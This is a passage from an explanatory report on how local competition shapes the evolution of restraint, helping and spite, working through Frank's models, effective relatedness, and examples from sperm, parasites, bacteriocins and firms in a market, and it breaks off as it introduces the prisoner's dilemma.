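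Suppose 20% of a population carry a gene for restraint, each individual has only one copy of each gene, and relatedness, r, is 0.5. The gene's frequency in a carrier is 1, which is 0.8 above the population average. The frequency in the carrier's group is half as far above the average, at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Measured against the whole population, relatedness is therefore (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

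If half of the competition is local, half of the carrier's rivals come from its own group, where the frequency is 0.6, and half from the population at large, where it is 0.2, so the average frequency among its rivals is 0.4. Relatedness measured against these rivals is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or one-third, the value in the table of restraint for r = 0.5 and s = 0.5.

This is true in general. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* contains the same definition in another form, R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the similarity between the helper and those it helps, and Q̄ is the similarity between random members of the population used for comparison. In Frank's model, an individual's similarity to its group is r. A share s of its rivals also have the similarity r, and the others have a similarity of zero, so the average similarity to rivals is rs. Inserting these values gives

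**R = (r − rs)/(1 − rs) = r(1 − s)/(1 − rs)**

which is exactly the stable level of restraint. The result of the basic model, 1 − z* = r, therefore becomes 1 − z* = R. Restraint still equals relatedness, but relatedness to competitors, which biologists call effective relatedness.

This form also works for any mixture of rivals. Suppose half of an individual's competition comes from its own group, with a correlation of 0.5, 30% from a neighbouring group, with a correlation of 0.2, and 20% from strangers, with a correlation of 0. The average similarity to its rivals is then 0.25 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.31, so R is (0.5 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.28. If an individual's rivals are on average as similar to it as the members of its group are, the numerator is zero and no restraint evolves. Alexander raised this problem in 1974.

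#### Sperm and queens

Pizzari and Foster apply the idea to sperm, which compete mainly with other sperm inside the same female. A male has two copies of each gene and puts one in each sperm, so if one sperm carries a rare gene, another from the same male carries it half the time. Measured against the whole population, the relatedness between his sperm is 0.5. But if a female mates with only one male, all the competing sperm are his. Two of his sperm are then no more alike than any two competitors, so their effective relatedness is zero, and selection favours sperm that promote only their own success.

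If the female also mates with a second male who contributes the same number of sperm, half of the rivals are unrelated. The average similarity to rivals falls to 0.25, and the effective relatedness between sperm of the same male becomes (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one-third. Competition from the second male's sperm makes it worthwhile for a sperm to help others from the same male.

Some observations of rodent sperm fit this reasoning. The sperm of wood mice use hooks on their heads to form trains of hundreds, which swim faster than single sperm. More than half of the sperm in a train go through the chemical reaction needed for fertilisation too early, so they can't fertilise an egg. Among related rodents, hooks tend to be more pronounced in species with larger testes, which are a sign that the sperm of several males often compete.

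However, a male benefits whenever his sperm cooperate against those of another male, so selection on males could have produced the same pattern. A sperm might also join a train because this improves its own chances, despite the risk of becoming useless. Pizzari and Foster regard both possibilities as open. They also assume that all competition between sperm takes place within a female. If sperm behaviour harmed the female, sperm in different females would compete as well, and the values would change.

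Their other example shows that relatedness can also change sign. A honeybee colony needs only one queen, and when two young queens emerge together, they fight to the death. They are typically half-sisters, with a relatedness of about 0.25 measured against all bees, which gives no reason to expect a fatal fight. But each queen competes for the colony only with the other. If one carries more copies of a gene than the average of the two, the other must carry fewer by the same amount, so their relatedness on this scale is −1.

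### Helping under local competition

In his 1998 book, Frank considers individuals that help their neighbours directly. Each unit of help costs the helper c and gives its neighbourhood a benefit b. He divides an individual's reproduction by the average reproduction of its rivals, as in the model of the commons, and finds that helping spreads if

**r[b − s(b − c)] − c > 0**

Each unit of help adds b offspring to the group and takes c from the helper, for a net gain of b − c. A share s of these extra offspring, called the scale of competition and also written a, compete for places with the group's own members. This competition reduces the benefit of helping from b to b − s(b − c).

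If s is 0, this is Hamilton's rule in its usual form, rb − c > 0. If s is 1, it becomes rc − c > 0, which can't be true however large the benefit is, because r can't be greater than 1.

Suppose help costs 1 offspring and brings 3, and r is 0.5, the same numbers as for the full sisters. Helping then spreads under global competition. With local competition the condition is 0.5(3 − 2s) − 1 > 0, which simplifies to 0.5 − s > 0. Helping spreads if less than half of the competition is local, and it dies out if more than half is. The threshold changes with relatedness and with the benefit:

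| r | b | c | Helping spreads if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | never |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 0.89 |

A larger benefit can make up for some local competition, but the benefit required rises quickly as competition becomes more local. At r = 0.5, the benefit must be more than twice the helper's loss if competition is global, more than three times if half of it is local, and more than eleven times if 90% is.

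We can apply the rule to the two groups of ten. A cooperator lives in a group where on average 68% of members cooperate, itself included, and a non-cooperator lives in one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is r. With b = 5 and c = 1, the condition 0.36(5 − 4s) − 1 > 0 holds if s is below 0.556. Counting the offspring gave a threshold of 0.553. The thresholds differ slightly because the rule is exact only when individuals differ little in their number of offspring, and here some members have 40% more than others.

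#### Three ways to write the same condition

Frank's condition also follows from effective relatedness, R. Replacing r with R in Hamilton's rule gives Rb > c. Writing out R and multiplying both sides by 1 − rs gives r(1 − s)b > c(1 − rs), which rearranges to r[b − s(b − c)] − c > 0.

Platt and Bever note that theorists have put the effect of local competition in three different places. Some add it to the cost, some subtract it from the benefit, and some change the relatedness. With b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the numbers are as follows:

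| Where local competition enters | Benefit, weighted by relatedness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the cost | rb = 1.50 | c + rs(b − c) = 1.25 |
| Subtracted from the benefit | r[b − s(b − c)] = 1.25 | c = 1.00 |
| Included in relatedness | Rb = 1.29 | c = 1.00 |

Helping spreads in all three cases, and the three versions always give the same result on whether it does. The sizes of their terms differ, so a value of relatedness or benefit from one study can't simply be used in another's formula. Putting R into a formula that already reduces the benefit to account for competition counts that competition twice.

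#### Cooperation between the first replicators

The same condition appears in a model of a very different system. Many biologists think life began with RNA molecules that could copy themselves. Some of these may have acted as enzymes that copied others, leaving themselves less time to be copied. Levin and West (2017), in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, ask what proportion of a molecule's copies should become enzymes.

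In one version of the model, an enzyme can't benefit from other enzymes, so at most half of the copies become enzymes, even if all the molecules in a group are identical. Enzymes evolve only if Frank's condition for helping is met, r[b − s(b − c)] − c > 0, where r is the ordinary relatedness within the group. With a relatedness of 0.5, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 (so that an enzyme leaves no copies), the stable proportion of enzymes is 11% under global competition (s = 0). It falls to 7% if a quarter of the competition is local (s = 0.25), and to zero if half is (s = 0.5).

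The chemistry determines how local the competition is. Copies that drift slowly from where they formed stay near identical molecules but compete with them for the same building blocks. If copies live in primitive cells that divide and merge with others, groups can compete more widely. Levin and West expect local competition to have been common, so early replicators would have needed some way to escape it. These results come from a model, not experiments, and nobody knows what b, c or s were at the origin of life. Still, the model shows that Frank's condition doesn't depend on the exact form of his equations.

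### What the model assumes

Frank's formula treats r and s as independent, and researchers have changed one while keeping the other fixed in laboratory experiments with bacteria. In nature, however, the two often change together, because neighbours tend to be both relatives and rivals.

The model also assumes that individuals compete for shares of the resource only within their group. An individual's share depends on x/y, its competitiveness relative to its own group, even when s is 0. The scale of competition affects only the next step, when the offspring of different groups compete for places.

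A single value of s may not fit a whole species, because males and females can compete on different scales. In the fig wasps, sons compete inside the fig and daughters compete more widely, so selection favours more daughters. In other species, males disperse and females compete for food or nest sites close to home. Extra daughters then compete mostly with their female neighbours, so Frank expects selection to favour more sons.

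Finally, the model counts the effect of restraint in only one generation. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank 2011) considers a longer-lasting effect under fully global competition. Frank imagines a colony that grows for several generations before it sends out migrants, and that survives better the larger it is. Restraint in an early generation makes the colony larger in every later one, so its benefit accumulates.

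In this model, the ratio of restraint to competitiveness is r(1 + γ)/(1 − r), instead of r/(1 − r) as in the basic model. Here γ is the number of generations of growth still to come, multiplied by a measure of how strongly survival depends on size. For a colony that grows for five generations, with r equal to 0.25 and that measure equal to 1, γ is 4 in the first generation and the stable restraint is 0.63. Restraint then falls in each generation and reaches 0.25, the same as in the basic model, in the last generation of growth. The founders hold back more than twice as much as the last generation, although relatedness within the colony is the same throughout.

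## Which competition is local: the contest for shares, the limit on group output, and timing

In the model so far, individuals compete for shares of a resource only with members of their own group, and the scale of competition, s, describes the later competition for places in the next generation. However, the contest for shares can also extend beyond the group. Restraint decreases when competition for places becomes more local, but increases when the contest for shares does. So if we know only that competition in a species is local, we can predict little about restraint until we know which competition is meant.

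### The contest for shares

Plants that share a patch of soil may use what they take from it to make pollen. This pollen competes with the neighbours' pollen if it stays in the patch, and with pollen from the whole population if the wind spreads it widely. In both cases, plants that take too much exhaust their own patch.

In his 2025 article, Frank describes this range with a number a, the share of the direct contest that takes place against an individual's own group. Fitness is then

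w = x/[ay + (1 − a)ȳ] × (1 − y)

where ȳ is the average competitiveness of the whole population. If a is 1, this is the basic model. If a is 0, an individual's share depends on how its competitiveness compares with that of the population, but the damage still affects only its own group.

Adding up small percentage changes gives the stable value, as it did for s. If everyone has competitiveness z* and one individual raises its own by a tiny amount d, its group's average rises by rd.

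1. The individual's greater competitiveness increases w by the proportion d/z*.
2. The average competitiveness of its rivals rises by ard, because only the share a of them belong to its group. This reduces w by ard/z*.
3. The value of the group's resource falls by rd, which reduces w by rd/(1 − z*).

At the stable value these effects add up to zero, so (1 − ar)/z* = r/(1 − z*). Multiplying out gives (1 − ar)(1 − z*) = rz*, and therefore

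**z* = (1 − ar)/(1 + r − ar)**

With r = 0.5, restraint is 0.5 if the contest is fully local and only 0.33 if it is fully global. Suppose everyone has a competitiveness of 0.5 and one individual moves up to 0.6. Because r = 0.5, its group then averages 0.55, so the resource is worth 0.45. In a local contest, the individual's fitness falls from 0.5 to (0.6/0.55) × 0.45 = 0.49. In a global contest, its rivals still average 0.5, so its fitness rises to (0.6/0.5) × 0.45 = 0.54. An individual gains less by competing harder against similar neighbours than against strangers, because the neighbours tend to compete harder too.

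The table shows the stable level of restraint:

| | Contest fully local (a = 1) | Half local (a = 0.5) | Fully global (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| r = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| r = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When the contest is global, even a group of identical individuals shows only half of full restraint. Its members can't gain at each other's expense, but together they can take shares from other groups. A global contest removes restraint completely only if r is zero, whereas a fixed group output removes it even when r is above zero.

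The notation makes the two effects easy to confuse. Frank's 1998 book uses the letter a for the scale of competition, which this report calls s. His 2025 article uses a for the scale of the contest and s for how often groups compete, which this report calls f.

### The contest and the limit on output together

Frank published the model with a and the model with s separately, and neither publication contains the combination that follows. It takes the contest from one and the limit on group output from the other:

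w = x/[ay + (1 − a)z*] × (1 − y)/[s(1 − y) + (1 − s)(1 − z*)]

An individual that raises its competitiveness by d still gains d/z* and loses ard/z* and rd/(1 − z*). It also gets back srd/(1 − z*), because the resource of some of its rivals deteriorates as well. Setting the sum to zero gives (1 − ar)/z* = r(1 − s)/(1 − z*), or, as a ratio of competitiveness to restraint,

**z* : 1 − z* = (1 − ar) : r(1 − s)**

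The left side is the gain from competing harder, which a local contest reduces. The right side is the loss from the poorer resource, which a local limit on output reduces. With r = 0.5, the stable levels of restraint are:

| | Places fully global (s = 0) | Half local (s = 0.5) | 90% local (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest fully local (a = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Contest half local (a = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
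| Contest fully global (a = 0) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Restraint is 0.33 when all competition is global, and also when the contest is fully local and half of the places are local. A population with a fully local contest shows more restraint than one with only global competition if s is less than r, and less if s is greater than r. If a and s increase together, the limit on output has the larger effect, so restraint falls from 0.33 when both are 0 to 0.08 when both are 0.9.

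The combined formula assumes that the local limit cancels only what a group gains from a better resource. If each group has a fixed number of places, the limit would also cancel what its members take from other groups. The left side would then be 1 − r[a + s(1 − a)] instead of 1 − ar. With r = 0.5, a global contest (a = 0) and a half-local limit on places (s = 0.5), restraint would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. A wider contest would still reduce restraint, but by less.

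#### Parasites that infect neighbouring hosts

In nature, a limit on output can be hard to recognise. Several theorists expected parasites that infect mainly nearby hosts to evolve to exploit them less, because parasites in neighbouring hosts are related. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, found that this depends on whether hosts die and are born. In their simplest model, hosts fill every site of a network, and infected hosts recover and can be reinfected. Related parasites in neighbouring hosts then compete for the same uninfected hosts, and the stable level of exploitation is the same as in a fully mixed population.

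The result changes if hosts die and leave empty sites in which others can reproduce. New uninfected hosts can then appear near an infection, and purely local transmission favours restraint. This effect disappears if hosts breed so fast that hardly any sites stay empty. If some infections are local and others distant, parasites can even evolve to do more harm than in a mixed population. Relatedness between neighbours is therefore not enough to predict restraint. Lion and Boots derived their formulas by assuming that mutations have small effects and by approximating the spatial structure, but their simulations supported the main results.

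### Competition at many distances

A division into "own group" and "everyone else" is often too crude. A tree shades the trees next to it, but its roots may reach further. Frank therefore allows the contest and the damage to the resource to extend over different distances. He numbers the distances from 0, the individual's own patch, up to n steps away:

w = x/Σaᵢyᵢ × (1 − Σbᵢyᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the average competitiveness of individuals i steps away. The coefficient aᵢ is the probability that an individual contests its share with them, and bᵢ is the probability that their competitiveness affects the resource it uses. The correlation rᵢ measures how far their average competitiveness departs from the population average per unit departure by the individual. If an individual raises its competitiveness by d, the average competitiveness at distance i rises by rᵢd, and the same steps as before give

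**z* : 1 − z* = (1 − Σaᵢrᵢ) : Σbᵢrᵢ**

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within a patch, 0.2 with neighbouring patches and 0 two steps away. The weighted correlation is 0.5 for a process confined to the patch. It is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 for a process with 40% in the patch, 40% one step away and 20% two steps away.

| Contest for shares | Damage to the resource | Ratio of competitiveness to restraint | Restraint |
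|---|---|---|---|
| Confined | Confined | 0.50 : 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spread out | Confined | 0.72 : 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Confined | Spread out | 0.50 : 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Spread out | Spread out | 0.72 : 0.28 | 0.28 |

If damage spreads, greedy individuals harm fewer of their own kind and more strangers, so selection favours more greed. A local limit on output has the same effect on the formula. If half of an individual's damage falls on strangers, Σbᵢrᵢ is r/2, as it is when s is 0.5. So a biologist who finds little restraint among similar neighbours can't tell from the formula whether the cause is a local limit on output or damage that spreads too far.

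Frank's formula still divides space into patches. Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, simulated a population without fixed groups. Individuals moved slowly across a plane and could help those nearby, which reduced their own reproduction. They competed for resources over a distance four times the range of help. Under these conditions, they formed separate colonies. Colonies with more helpers became denser and split more often. Within each colony, though, individuals that helped less spread until the colony collapsed, and a neighbouring colony split and took its place.

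Average helping increased over the first 3,200 generations. To find out where the selection for it came from, Doekes and Hermsen drew circles of different sizes around points in the plane and compared individuals within each circle. In circles with a radius up to about the range of competition for resources, selection within circles worked against helping, but selection between circles favoured it and was stronger. When they moved every individual to a random position at each step, helping did not evolve. In Frank's terms, competition that reaches further than help corresponds to a low s, since helpers then compete partly with individuals they haven't helped.

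### How often groups compete

Competition between groups may also be rarer than competition within them. Microbes in a host, for example, may compete for many generations before any of them reach a new host. Frank gives competition between groups a frequency f relative to competition within groups, and writes fitness as

w = (x/y)(1 − y)^f

The frequency f is an exponent because fitness multiplies over time. If individuals compete for shares ten times for each time groups compete, their fitness over the whole cycle is (x/y)¹⁰ × (1 − y). Taking the tenth root doesn't change which individuals do best, and it gives (x/y)(1 − y)^0.1, so f is 0.1.

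An individual that raises its competitiveness by d gains (1 − r)d/z* in its share and loses frd/(1 − z*) through its group. Setting these equal gives z* : 1 − z* = (1 − r) : rf, and therefore

**z* = (1 − r)/(1 − r + rf)**

Here f replaces 1 − s in the earlier formula. With r = 0.5, restraint is 0.50 if groups compete as often as individuals do, 0.33 if they compete half as often, and 0.09 if they compete a tenth as often. Competition between groups that happens a tenth as often therefore has the same effect as frequent competition that is 90% local.

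Frank also applies the formula to whole species, using George Williams's hypothetical example in which smaller horses do better within each species but species of larger horses survive longer. In this case large size takes the place of restraint, and r is the share of the variation in size that lies between species. If r is 0.9 and species compete as often as individuals, the stable value for size is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If species compete a tenth as often, it is 0.47. Species die out and split far more rarely than that, so selection between species can prevail only if nearly all the variation lies between them. Frank says the model is too simple for the evolution of size.

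#### Groups that compete with neighbouring groups

The formula for f assumes that each group competes with all others. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, placed groups in a ring and compared two rules for which group is replaced when another reproduces. Under the global rule, the new group can replace any group in the ring. Under the local rule, it nearly always replaces one of its parent's two neighbours. Under both rules, cooperators reproduce less than others in their group, by an amount that depends on the cost c, and groups with more cooperators reproduce more, by an amount that depends on the benefit b.

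If there are many groups and selection is weak, cooperation spreads when

- b/c > (p/q) × (1 − r₀)/(nr₀) under the global rule,
- b/c > (p/q) × (1 − r₀)/[n(r₀ − r₁)] under the local rule.

Suppose groups have ten members (n = 10), individuals reproduce ten times as often as groups (p/q = 10), relatedness within a group (r₀) is 0.5 and relatedness to members of a neighbouring group (r₁) is 0.3. The benefit must then be more than the cost under the global rule, and more than 2.5 times the cost under the local one. The local threshold is higher because migration makes neighbouring groups similar, so a cooperative group mostly competes with other cooperative groups.

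r₀ tends to be higher under the local rule, and a higher r₀ favours cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen nevertheless proved that cooperation always requires a greater benefit under the local rule when there are more than three groups. They conclude that researchers have been too optimistic when using field data to estimate how easily cooperation could have evolved by group selection, because the usual method assumes that groups compete globally.

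### Short-sighted evolution within hosts

If groups compete rarely, their members may evolve in the meantime. Frank simulated a population that alternates between competition within groups and competition between groups. In the first phase, competition within groups raised average competitiveness by about 20%. When the groups then competed to colonise new patches, average competitiveness dropped by about 40%, because the less competitive groups produced more colonists. These swings became smaller as competitiveness approached its stable value.

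How competitive the viruses appear therefore depends on when a biologist takes the sample. Viruses from a long-established infection should be more competitive than those that start new infections, because hosts that suffered less harm contribute more of the viruses that start new infections.

New mutations make this effect much stronger. If a single strain infects each host, r is 1 at the start, and the basic model predicts full restraint. But a large viral population goes through many generations in one host and mutates often, so faster-growing variants are almost certain to appear and take over. These variants can outgrow their neighbours even if they later kill the host and end their own line. Bruce Levin and James Bull described this process, known as short-sighted evolution, in 1994.

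It also reduces the correlation that would favour restraint. Suppose a strain with a competitiveness of 0.2 infects one host and a strain with 0.4 infects another. All the variation lies between the two hosts, so r is 1. Later, mutants with a competitiveness of 0.9 make up nine-tenths of the parasites in each host. Average competitiveness is now 0.83 in the first host and 0.85 in the second. Only 0.3% of the variation lies between the hosts, so r has fallen to 0.003.

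An estimate of r from the number of strains that founded an infection can therefore be far too high. A harmful infection also isn't evidence that several strains are competing in the host, because a single strain can become harmful by itself. Frank argues that a lower f and a lower r can represent this process in the simple formulas, but the formulas don't show how fast it happens because they leave out the mutation rate, the population size and the time between transmissions.

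### The stage at which restraint pays

The benefit of restraint also depends on when a group sends out migrants. Some kinds of cooperation help a group grow faster without increasing its maximum size. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (2013), a study of bacteria that swarm across a surface, points out that such benefits are temporary. Suppose two colonies each start from one cell and can grow to 1,024. The cooperative colony doubles every hour and the other every two hours. After eight hours they have 256 and 16 cells, so the cooperative colony sends out far more migrants. After twenty hours both are full and send out the same number, as if group output were fixed and s were 1.

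The study mentions an earlier experiment with engineered bacteria in which cooperators had the advantage only when the researchers sampled the populations while they were still growing. Swarming, by contrast, has a lasting benefit because it lets the colony spread into new space, which raises the limit on group output.

Early restraint brings a more lasting benefit if larger colonies also survive better, as in Frank's model of a growing colony, where restraint declines as the colony ages. The increase in restraint is largest when the correlation, r, is fairly low. When γ, the model's measure of the survival benefits still to come, is 4, the largest possible increase is close to the one in the earlier example, where the founders' restraint rose from 0.25 to 0.63. With the same γ, restraint rises only from 0.05 to 0.21 when r is 0.05, and from 0.75 to 0.94 when r is 0.75. If r is zero, restraint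 stays at zero however much the colony would gain from it, because an individual's own restraint then has no effect on the group's average.

The decline of restraint with age depends on two assumptions. Frank assumes that individuals can adjust their behaviour as the colony grows. If they can't, selection favours a compromise between the levels that suit each generation. He also assumes that cooperation works in small colonies. If cells cooperate by releasing a substance that works only above a certain concentration, a small colony can't produce enough of it, and restraint would probably increase as the colony grows.

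The members of a group can become more competitive as the group ages, either because the same genotype changes its behaviour, as in Frank's colony model, or because mutants replace the founders, as in short-sighted evolution. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting microbes from an old colony or infection start a new one. Microbes that had only adjusted their behaviour should become restrained again, whereas mutants should be competitive from the start.

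## Strangers and spite: when a neighbour's loss counts as one's own gain

Under local competition, a neighbour's extra offspring take places that an individual's own offspring could have filled. Selection can then favour spite, in which an individual harms its neighbours at some loss to itself.

### How much a neighbour's success counts

Suppose an individual that helps gives up c offspring and brings the other members of its group b offspring in total. If it helps slightly more than average, its relative fitness changes in three ways for each unit of extra help:

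1. It loses c.
2. Its group mates tend to help more too, by ρ units, so it receives ρb.
3. The group's average helping rises by r units, and each unit adds b − c offspring. A share s of the individual's rivals belong to its group, so its rivals' average output rises by sr(b − c), which reduces its relative fitness by the same amount.

Helping spreads if −c + ρb − sr(b − c) > 0, which we can rearrange as b(ρ − sr) > c(1 − sr). Dividing by 1 − sr gives Hamilton's rule with a new coefficient:

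**b × (ρ − sr)/(1 − sr) > c**

The fraction is the weight of a group mate's success. It is the effective relatedness from the model of the commons, except that it covers only the other members and not the individual itself. Under global competition it equals ρ. For strangers, ρ is 0 and r is 1/N, so the weight is −s/(N − s):

| Group size | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.33 | −1 |
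| 3 | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| 20 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Under fully local competition the weight is −1/(N − 1), which is −1 in a pair and −1/2 in a group of three. In a group of three, selection therefore favours harming a group mate if the victim loses more than twice as much as the attacker gives up.

For example, three strangers in a group with a fixed number of places would each have 10 offspring, but one gives up 1 of its own to destroy 2 of a neighbour's. The attacker, victim and bystander then have 9, 8 and 10, so the attacker's share is 9 out of 27, one-third as before. If it destroys 3, they have 9, 7 and 10, and its share rises to 34.6%. The bystander's share rises further, to 38.5%, although it has given up nothing. In larger groups, more of the benefit goes to bystanders, so the attacker must destroy more offspring for each one it gives up if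 it is to gain.

If all competition is local, the weight is −1/(N − 1) for relatives as well as strangers, as long as the pairwise correlation is below 1. For two siblings, ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.75, so the weight is (0.5 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = −1, the same as for the two honeybee queens that fight to the death. When competition is only partly local, the weight is still negative for strangers, but for relatives it is negative only if s is greater than ρ/r, which is 0.67 for two siblings and 0.83 for five.

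### Negative relatedness

Hamilton realised in 1970 that his rule allows spite. If the benefit to the recipient and relatedness are both negative, their product is positive and can exceed the cost. But he thought relatedness could be strongly negative only in tiny populations, and he called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argue that the conditions for spite are less restrictive, because only the set of individuals competing with each other has to be small, not the whole species. They start from the fact that an individual's average relatedness to its competitors, itself included, must be zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so with N competitors, including itself, 1/N + R(N − 1)/N = 0, and its relatedness R to each of the others is −1/(N − 1). They also point out that several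 earlier models had produced spite because they assumed local competition, although the modellers rarely treated this as the reason.

In 1982 Robert Boyd objected that harming others under local competition is often just selfishness, since the attacker benefits from having weaker rivals. Gardner and West reply that measuring relatedness relative to rivals already counts this benefit, both for the attacker and for its relatives. They use "cost" only for what the attacker loses before competition has its effect. Both ways of counting predict the same behaviour, so the disagreement is about terminology.

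#### Telling victims apart

An individual that can recognise its kin can direct harm at non-relatives, which makes the weight of their success more negative. In some fig wasps, the males competing inside a fig have jaws strong enough to behead a rival. If a male shares a fig with two brothers and two unrelated males, his average similarity to the five, himself included, is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.4. The weight of an unrelated male's success is then (0 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or −0.67, compared with −0.25 if all five were strangers. The weight of a brother's success is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6, or +0.17, so he should fight only the unrelated males. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, notes that nobody had tested whether male fig wasps recognise their brothers.

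Many bacterial strains release bacteriocins, toxins that mostly kill members of their own species. The genes for a toxin are linked to a gene for immunity, so the toxin spares the producer's own strain. In *Escherichia coli*, a cell has to burst to release its toxin. If a proportion k of the cells in a group belong to the producer's strain, the weight of another strain's success is −sk/(1 − sk). For n equally common strains, this is −s/(n − s), the formula for strangers with strains in place of individuals. Spite is therefore favoured as much between two strains of a million cells each as between two lone rivals, provided that competition is equally local.

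Gardner's model also gives the proportion of its resources that each strain should spend on toxin. The values below assume, as in his illustration, that toxin reduces the producer's growth in proportion to what it spends, while the damage to victims increases with the square root of the dose:

| Equally common strains | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
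| 5 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A strain alone in a host has no rivals to kill, and when ten strains share a host, most of the benefit of killing a rival goes to the other survivors. Spite should therefore be most common when the proportion of kin is intermediate, a prediction biologists have since tested on bacteria. Strains that poison each other also grow more slowly and do less harm to their host, so Gardner predicts that virulence is lowest at intermediate kinship. The basic theory instead predicts that virulence rises steadily as more strains share a host.

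Green-beard genes can also direct harm at non-carriers. Suppose 1% of a population carry a gene that makes them attack everyone who lacks it. A carrier's relatedness to a non-carrier, measured against the whole population, is (0 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about −0.01, so the gene can hardly begin to spread. But if a carrier competes only with three non-carriers, the gene's frequency among the four is 0.25 and relatedness is −0.33. In red fire ants, which have a gene of this kind, workers that carry one variant kill queens that lack it.

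#### Hamilton's and Wilson's versions of spite

The biologist E. O. Wilson considered negative relatedness implausible. In 1975 he proposed that harming others could evolve if it benefited a third party closely enough related to the actor, even if the victim was not negatively related to the actor.

Gardner and West show that whether a case fits Hamilton's or Wilson's version of spite depends on the population used for comparison. In many ant, bee and wasp colonies, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves more food for the queen's sons. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.15 to other workers' sons, and that the two groups are equally numerous. Both values are positive, so egg-eating looks like Wilson's spite, which is favoured because it helps the queen's sons. But the young males compete for food inside the colony, and the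 worker's average relatedness to them is 0.20. Measured against that average, its relatedness to other workers' sons is (0.15 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or −0.06, which makes egg-eating Hamilton's spite.

When the total is fixed, there may be no clear boundary between harming some individuals and helping others. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) treats this as the most difficult case for separating the two, because benefits to some individuals must then come from costs to others. A worker should behave the same way whether the act is called altruism or spite.

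### Relative payoff in games and markets

Game theorists reached the same result without relatedness. The usual definition of a stable strategy assumes an infinite population, in which one newcomer can't change the average payoff of everyone else, but in a population of N it can. A newcomer spreads if its payoff exceeds the average payoff of the other N − 1, which it can achieve by raising its own payoff or lowering theirs. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that stable behaviour is therefore spiteful, and more so the smaller the population. A player that maximises its own payoff minus the others' average gives each of the others' payoffs a weight of −1/(N − 1), as under fully local competition. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), a model of bargaining, spite also becomes rarer as the population grows, provided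 selection is strong.

The economist Milton Friedman conjectured that firms survive if they behave as though they maximised profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this fails when firms are large enough to affect the market price. A firm that gives up some profit may harm its rivals more than itself and so be more likely to survive than they are.

An example is the market in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007), where three firms produce at no cost and the price is 120 minus their total output. The firms would earn most together if each produced 20, for a profit of 1,200 each. But each could then earn more by producing more. Only when all three produce 30 can no firm increase its profit by changing its output alone.

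| Output of firm A | Output of B and C, each | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 300 | 400 |

If firm A raises its output from 30 to 40, its profit falls by 100 but each rival's falls by 300, so A becomes the most profitable firm. If the others copy it for that reason, all three produce 40 and earn nothing. A firm that then goes back to 30 earns 300 while the others earn 400, so nobody copies it. All firms sell at the same price, so the largest producer earns the most whenever the price is above the cost of production.

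Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved that firms which copy success and occasionally experiment all end up in the long run at the Walrasian, or competitive, output, where price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including the use of a common resource.

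The outcome depends on the scale of comparison. Suppose there are many separate markets of three firms, and a share s of each firm's competition is with the three firms in its own market, itself included. Adding up the effects of a small increase in output, as for the stable value z*, gives (1 − s/3)/q = (1 − s)/p, where q is the output of each firm and p is the price. The stable output rises from 30 when s is 0 to 33.3 when s is 0.5 and 40 when s is 1.

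Vega Redondo's result is sensitive to small differences between firms. If one firm gets a fixed bonus of 50 and all produce 40, it can cut its output to 39 and earn 39 + 50 = 89, while the others earn 40. The others copy it, although it earns more only because of the bonus. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, if firms can change their output in small enough steps, any output shared by all of them can occur in the long run. But when they had students play the game in groups of three for 60 rounds, the bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 without it and 34.7 with it, and 40 was the most common choice in both cases. The players did not know how the game calculated their payoffs, but they saw what the others chose and earned, so imitation was an obvious strategy.

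### The prisoner's dilemma under local competition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to help the other. Suppose a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 3. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, they gain nothing. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does.

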